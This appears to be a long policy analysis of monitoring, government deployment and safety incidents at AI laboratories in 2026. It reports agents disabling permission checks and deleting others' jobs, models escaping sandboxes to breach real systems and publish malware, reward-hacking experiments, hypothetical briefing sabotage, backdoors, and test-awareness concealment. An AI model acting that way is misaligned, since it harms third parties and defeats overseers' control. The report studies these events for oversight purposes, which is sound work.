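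Even a perfect audit of PSP or EFS would leave the text exposed while the model reads it. OpenAI is working on this with Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from the company while the model is running. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed test on November 25 for a small group of companies, with no date for a wider release. If it works, OpenAI will have to run its classifiers inside the sealed environment too, and will depend entirely on their signals to detect problems.

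## Government and classified networks

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank keeps its own transcripts, but Anthropic still gets an alert when its software finds signs of an attack. When the US military runs Claude on a classified network, Anthropic gets neither transcripts nor alerts.

Classified work combines several problems that other customers have separately. The material may include the names of informants or the plan for a raid, so a leak can get people killed. The tasks may include breaking into a foreign army's computers, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block for almost everyone else. The developer's ordinary safety staff aren't allowed to read the transcripts, because only people who hold a security clearance and need the material for their job may see it. Agencies also keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a developer can't connect to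 one from an ordinary office.

A government agency can still store every prompt and answer and have its own inspectors search them, which helps it catch a spy on its staff. But unless the agency shares those records, Anthropic cannot use them to discover that its model has started to misbehave or that the agency is using the model in ways the contract forbids.

### How Claude reaches government networks

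US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that runs on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude Gov's protections differ from those on the commercial model.

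| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Similar training, adjusted so that the model refuses less |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with offensive cyber operations allowed |

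The department's usage policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Anthropic had held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, since before the dispute. The clearance allowed it to support classified projects but did not give it access to the department's transcripts.

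The risk scores could serve the same purpose as the alerts a bank receives if the agency reads them. But Anthropic would not learn how many high scores there were or whether anyone investigated them.

Some sensitive government work takes place outside classified networks. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic has made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive US government work. Approved teams can use it on material covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. Under those rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A developer would therefore have to check a reviewer's nationality before letting them read such a transcript, even though it is unclassified.

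Government teams have good reason to want the strongest model. The defense contractor Booz Allen said one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Participants in Anthropic's earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic has not published how serious these were or how many the participants have fixed, so the total is a poor measure of how much safer the systems became.

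### A model that slants what officials read

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers how a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. One of its eight pathways is "decision sabotage" in a major government, where a model uses its influence over what officials read to push the government toward the model's own goals.

Suppose Claude condenses 400 reports into a daily briefing for a senior defense official, and the model has somehow acquired a preference for governments giving AI systems more authority. It could leave out two or three reports of AI failures each day. Everything in the briefings would be accurate, but the official would gradually form a mistaken view of how reliable AI systems are.

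Anthropic expects a model would have to do this often, across many dealings with officials and their advisers, without its behavior becoming obvious. The company believes governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside frontier AI developers.

Anthropic had reached a similar view earlier. Its *2025 pilot risk report* concentrated on use inside the company and inside a major government, because its models would probably have the most power there. The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview listed six risk pathways, none of them specific to governments, perhaps because so few organizations had the model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* lists the eight pathways in the August report, which again include undermining decisions within major governments.

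### Why Anthropic considered the risk low

In February Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". For government use, it relied most on its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which found no consistent goals that would lead the model to sabotage decisions. It gave moderate weight to governments' caution in adopting new technology. It gave little weight to monitoring, because it can see much less of other organizations' use than of its own. Anthropic still thought users would have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage, either from the model's visible reasoning or from clumsy recommendations.

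The chance of catching a model that slants its briefings depends on how many briefings the agency checks. Suppose the model slants 5% of them, and an analyst who compares a slanted briefing with its sources notices the problem one time in five. Each check then has a 1% chance of exposing the model. The chance of catching it is about 18% if the agency checks 20 briefings and about 87% if it checks 200. Anthropic can't see how many an agency actually checks.

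The argument therefore rests mainly on tests that Anthropic runs before an agency gets the model. Anthropic acknowledges that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. It is particularly concerned about backdoors, hidden behaviors that an adversary plants in a model and triggers later. An ordinary test could miss a backdoor triggered only by something found in classified work. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one unlikely.

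Anthropic assessed Claude Gov separately. The main version in February was Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly retrained to refuse less in classified settings. In the tests, another Claude model acting as an investigator tried to draw out bad behavior. Claude Gov differed little or not at all from the ordinary model in deception or sabotage, and Anthropic saw no specific reason for concern about sabotage.

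Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic considered this relevant to misuse but not very relevant to sabotage. That distinction is reasonable, but the result matters for the two contractual bans. The live monitoring cannot intervene, so the model's refusals, which the retraining weakened, are the main technical obstacle to a forbidden use.

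Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic thinks this is because models tend to mention tests when they refuse a request, and Claude Gov refuses less often. If so, it may recognize tests about as often as before without saying so, which makes its good behavior in tests harder to interpret.

Anthropic also listed events that would call its assessment into question, including credible evidence that a major government that uses Claude relies on any language model heavily enough for the model to influence high-stakes decisions. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This does not show that Claude steered an important decision, but supporting wartime operations is very different from the cautious adoption Anthropic had counted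 on.

Another such event is deploying a new model where one of the pathways clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see the model's behavior. An agency might easily have 25 such people, but on a classified network Anthropic would have to rely on the agency to say so. The February argument also supported a more confident rating than the one Anthropic has given since August.

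### The dispute with the Department of War

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations from emails and sworn statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible in surveillance. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

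The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the supply chain designation would imply that it was a danger.

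Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth made two formal designations, one under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged them on March 9 in separate courts in California and Washington.

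### Two courts, two answers

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government had first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after the department installed it. It later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also noted that the department had cleared Anthropic for secret work and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million when the bans were already in the contract.

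The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation, made under FASCSA, by two votes to one on September 25. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

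The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found that staff there had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that refusals can disrupt government work, but it is poor evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less.

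The government also offered evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. If the government's account is right, its fear of losing Claude at a critical moment had some basis in experience.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent, which nobody had shown. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority's reasoning could apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill. It could also apply to other AI developers, since all of them use training to shape what their models will do.

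Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on November 20.

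The FASCSA designation remains in force for the department's contracts until the court acts, while Lin's injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish replacing Claude in classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said on CNBC in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or anything that Anthropic refuses to allow, but he did not rule out other uses.

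### OpenAI's terms for defense work

OpenAI also supplies the department, and its published terms contain similar bans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its defense contracts prohibit the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

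The department works with one company that publicly claims these limits and has blacklisted another for insisting on much the same ones, which counts against the argument that such limits make a supplier dangerous. The exact wording may explain part of the difference in treatment. A ban on "directing" autonomous weapons might still allow a model to identify targets for another system to attack, and a contract can define surveillance by reference to existing law, which leaves the government to decide what counts. Michael gave a different explanation in November, saying that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. But according to Lin, the negotiations had come down to two restrictions.

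The practical value of the three bans depends on where OpenAI's models run and who monitors them, which the bans do not settle. If OpenAI runs a model in a cloud it controls, and its employees with security clearances can see the classifiers' alerts, it has some chance of noticing a violation. If the department runs a copy on its own network and keeps the alerts, OpenAI must rely on the department's assurances, as Anthropic had to with Claude Gov.

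The ban on high-stakes automated decisions would be hard to check even with full transcripts. A record might show that a model recommended a target at 2:02 and an officer approved it at 2:03, but not whether the officer had thought about the recommendation or approved everything the model suggested.

### Who should decide what is permitted

The government's best argument is that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cause a deadly delay. An officer who depends on Claude to sort incoming reports can't wait for lawyers to work out whether a task counts as mass surveillance. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove the people in charge of it, but not Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of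 critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. It has tested Claude more than any customer has, and a supplier that knows its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. Surveillance law also rested on the assumption that the government could not afford to have someone read everything it may lawfully collect, and AI removes much of that limit. The department could always choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

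The government's argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It is also a fair reason to keep Claude out of a contractor's targeting software, because the restrictions would come with the product. But it is not a reason for a contractor to stop using Claude for payroll, which Hegseth's original announcement would have required.

### Whether anyone could check

Even if the department had accepted both bans, Anthropic could not have verified that the department was following them. The bans would still have had some effect, because an official who knows that a use breaks the contract can object to it or report it, and government lawyers may refuse to approve it. But Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only through a leak.

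The department is better able than Anthropic to check whether its fears are justified, because Anthropic cannot search the department's transcripts. Before relying on Claude Gov, the department can test it on realistic missions and see where it refuses. These tests will miss some rare situations, but the department can run as many as it likes on its own network.

A department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with the necessary clearances, could check compliance by sampling the prompts with the highest risk scores and publishing how many appeared to break the contract. The developer could also have a few cleared employees review alerts inside the government's facilities. Either arrangement would take time and expose secret material to more people, and the department might see the developer's reviews as another form of the veto that Hegseth rejected.

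The department has less reason to object to checks for misalignment, since neither it nor Anthropic wants a model to slant a general's briefings. The department could report such behavior to the developer without describing the operation involved, so the two sides could agree on these checks even if they never agree about surveillance or weapons.

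## Limits laboratories set on their own agents and outside testers

Anthropic can keep every transcript of its own employees' use of Claude without renegotiating a customer's contract. But section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources.

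According to ai.rud.is, outdated instructions led that agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover those agents either. One of them deleted many jobs that people had set to run on the cluster. Anthropic found out about the agents only because of the damage.

Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no transcript to confirm this. An overly broad command, an attempt to free up computers for the agent's own task, and deliberate sabotage would all leave the same jobs missing. An audit log from the cluster might show which account gave the command and when, but not why. The employee could explain the original task, but probably knew little about what the other agents were doing.

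Why the agent deleted the jobs affects what Anthropic should do next. If it typed a clumsy command, a safer delete tool would solve most of the problem. If it knew the jobs belonged to other people and deleted them anyway, the same model might do similar things elsewhere in the company, and Anthropic would need to look for them.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. By late August, it was building more to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These measures could prevent a repeat, but they don't record future unexpected failures. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all work on its most sensitive clusters.

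### The July incidents

The deleted jobs were on Anthropic's own machines. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests run without the usual safeguards.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox through a software flaw, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

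Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. An outside partner had built the tests as closed simulations but mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated organizations' accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used a login that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

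The UK AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the live internet in 122 runs, also in July. In the most serious of the ten runs that went wrong, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project it had picked by mistake.

These failures call for different restrictions. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox, while Anthropic needed to check that its partner's sandbox was closed. AISI's agents needed clear limits on their targets and a monitor that could stop them in time, since they were allowed online and a better sandbox would not have helped.

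Anthropic's count of three incidents was too low. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered whether these were the only ones. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, far longer than Anthropic normally keeps customers' transcripts.

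### What the transcripts did not settle

Even with full transcripts, Anthropic at first misjudged why its models had behaved this way. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that would have required them to stop.

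Researchers reached this view by restarting the models from points in the transcripts and editing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped by itself in July but continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

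A transcript of the deleted jobs would therefore have narrowed down the explanations but not settled which was right. Anthropic would also have had to test whatever reason the agent gave by rerunning the situation, which requires a transcript to start from.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies the same pattern in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, in which a model kept pursuing a goal after it had recognized a problem while reasoning. Newer models seem to have improved, but the problem remains. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would take such actions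 on real systems.

### The raised misalignment rating

These incidents were Anthropic's main reason for raising its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. AISI's runs influenced the decision most, even though Anthropic had not yet reviewed their transcripts. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Anthropic chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

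thezvi is inclined to call the risk "medium" and finds an inconsistency in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic separately rates the risk from engineered misalignment, where someone deliberately plants a harmful goal in a model, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so "very low" could not have been right. This objection is sound if both ratings use the same scale, though neither label has a strict definition.

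The new rating does not by itself restrict anything, and the restrictions that followed the July incidents were separate decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's plans for each major risk. For misalignment, Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The policy's only mention of limits on internal use is in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee it will.

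### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by August 31. In the meantime, the company moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The pause came in the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so outside testers may have had less time than usual with that model. Anthropic has not said how much testing it lost.

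Anthropic also paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward when it does well. The company stopped using the higher-risk tasks for several weeks while it adapted the new classifier to them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks still needed human review or a better classifier.

Anthropic had another reason to examine its practice tasks, because flawed ones can teach a model to cheat. In an experiment, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 tasks that could be won by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

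In April the company froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use as flawed, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Since then, human reviewers have sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a few flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic also made its largest known sacrifice before the July incidents. In the spring, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It was responding to Mythos's growing abilities and its own heavy use of agents, so these changes did not result from the July incidents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

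### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also paused frontier training efforts in August and shifted resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, the company removed many of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and checking identities.

In September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the stoppage, which ended on October 1, lasted 11 days.

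OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. Monitoring can therefore add a security risk, separate from any concern about privacy. For people to read a record while an agent is still running, the record has to leave the sandbox through some connection, and the agent may be able to use that connection to get out.

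The search also helped outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one.

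OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. It has set no date for ending this restriction. The models presumably have to practice online tasks on stored or simulated pages, which may leave them less prepared for the real web.

| What the company stopped | How long | What ended it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
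| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Over by August 31 | Stronger sandboxes, live blocking, conditions for testers | Less outside testing; amount not published |
| Anthropic: higher-risk practice tasks in training | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, with manual review for some tasks | Delayed training; amount not published |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 | Repairs, tighter networks, better monitoring and shutdown systems | 11 days of training and use, and a large amount of computing |
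| OpenAI: internet access during frontier training | Since October 1, with no end date | OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards are adequate | Not published |

Neither company has quantified what it lost by pausing, but the pace of progress allows a rough estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that rate, 11 days of work produces about as much progress as three weeks used to. An 11-day pause would lose less than that, since researchers can still plan experiments and prepare data.

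It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's repairs were sufficient. OpenAI said it found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by the company's monitors. But earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but the two groups have not verified the fixes. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic has reported far fewer cases, but the two companies may be counting different things.

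### Conditions for outside testers

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in one partner's tests, so the company has asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the tests must run in a sandbox without internet access, and the tester must confirm this before each evaluation. Beforehand, the tester should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. The tester should also make sure that the challenge can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for another way to complete it. Every prompt must tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. A live monitor must alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond those limits.

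Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review, or about one in 23,500, led to an incident. But developers run a very large number of these tests. If each run carried the same independent risk, another 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one more. Four of the six runs came from the same test, however, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in badly built tests. This supports Anthropic's decision to have testers check the setup before they start a test.

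The conditions may also make models look better behaved than they are. AISI's earlier runs with Astra showed that clear instructions make forbidden attacks much rarer. A tester who follows Anthropic's rule on prompts will therefore probably see fewer violations than occur in ordinary use, because many users never spell out the limits. Testers can still try vague instructions in a complete simulation, but the model may notice that the environment isn't real.

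Anthropic allows some tests with internet access if it and the tester can work out how to detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The exception is sensible, but it gives Anthropic some control over how outsiders test its models. The conditions do not apply to customers using Fable 5, whose safeguards stay on. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

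Developers also limit what outside reviewers may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of the section behind the new rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

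METR got much more access for its study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Like its customers, Anthropic has secrets that an outside monitor might expose.

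METR is also investigating the four incidents under broader terms. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement, signed by September, lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

### Whether unlogged work is off limits

Anthropic evidently had no general rule in August against using its strongest models for unmonitored work on sensitive systems, since it acknowledged that such work was still going on. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic says it now follows the same conditions internally that it sets for outside testers, which include live monitoring of every run.

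Anthropic's scaling policy sets out a broader plan, called "eyes on everything", to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. This would cover much of the same work as a ban on unlogged use. But the policy describes such plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a plan to log everything doesn't by itself require employees to stop work when logging is off.

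The goal may already be overdue, because Anthropic planned to reach it by the time AI had doubled the pace of its progress or could replace its researchers entirely. In August it judged that its models had not reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 5 McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

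Anthropic briefly restricted Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. As a precaution, it first let employees use the model only in parts of the company with better controls. By August, employees were using it heavily for coding and other work, but Anthropic had no plans to release it to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

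OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training is closer to a standing rule, because it applies to a whole category of work and has no end date. But it only limits what a model can reach and doesn't address whether the company keeps a transcript. An agent can do serious damage without internet access, as the one that deleted Anthropic's jobs did.

Anthropic therefore held its customers to a stricter standard in June than it had met itself. It would not let a bank use Fable 5 on ordinary code unless transcripts were kept for 30 days, yet one of its own employees had run agents on a very sensitive cluster with no transcripts. The employee's case was a lapse rather than a policy, and Anthropic knows its employees better than it knows whoever might be using a bank's stolen key. But the main danger inside the company is misalignment, and vetting employees does little to prevent that.

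A strict rule would be easier to apply inside a laboratory than at a bank, because the laboratory already owns the secrets in its transcripts. It could make its strongest models available only through a system that records each request, and configure sensitive clusters to reject any agent without a working log. If the logging system failed 1% of the time, agents would be idle for about seven hours a month.

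Stopping agents every time a log fails could still mean losing a lot of work. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls and is probably too high, but it helps explain why a laboratory would hesitate to stop its agents. For most work, a short gap in the record may be acceptable. But it would be reasonable to accept seven idle hours a month on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where an agent can destroy other people's work before anyone notices.
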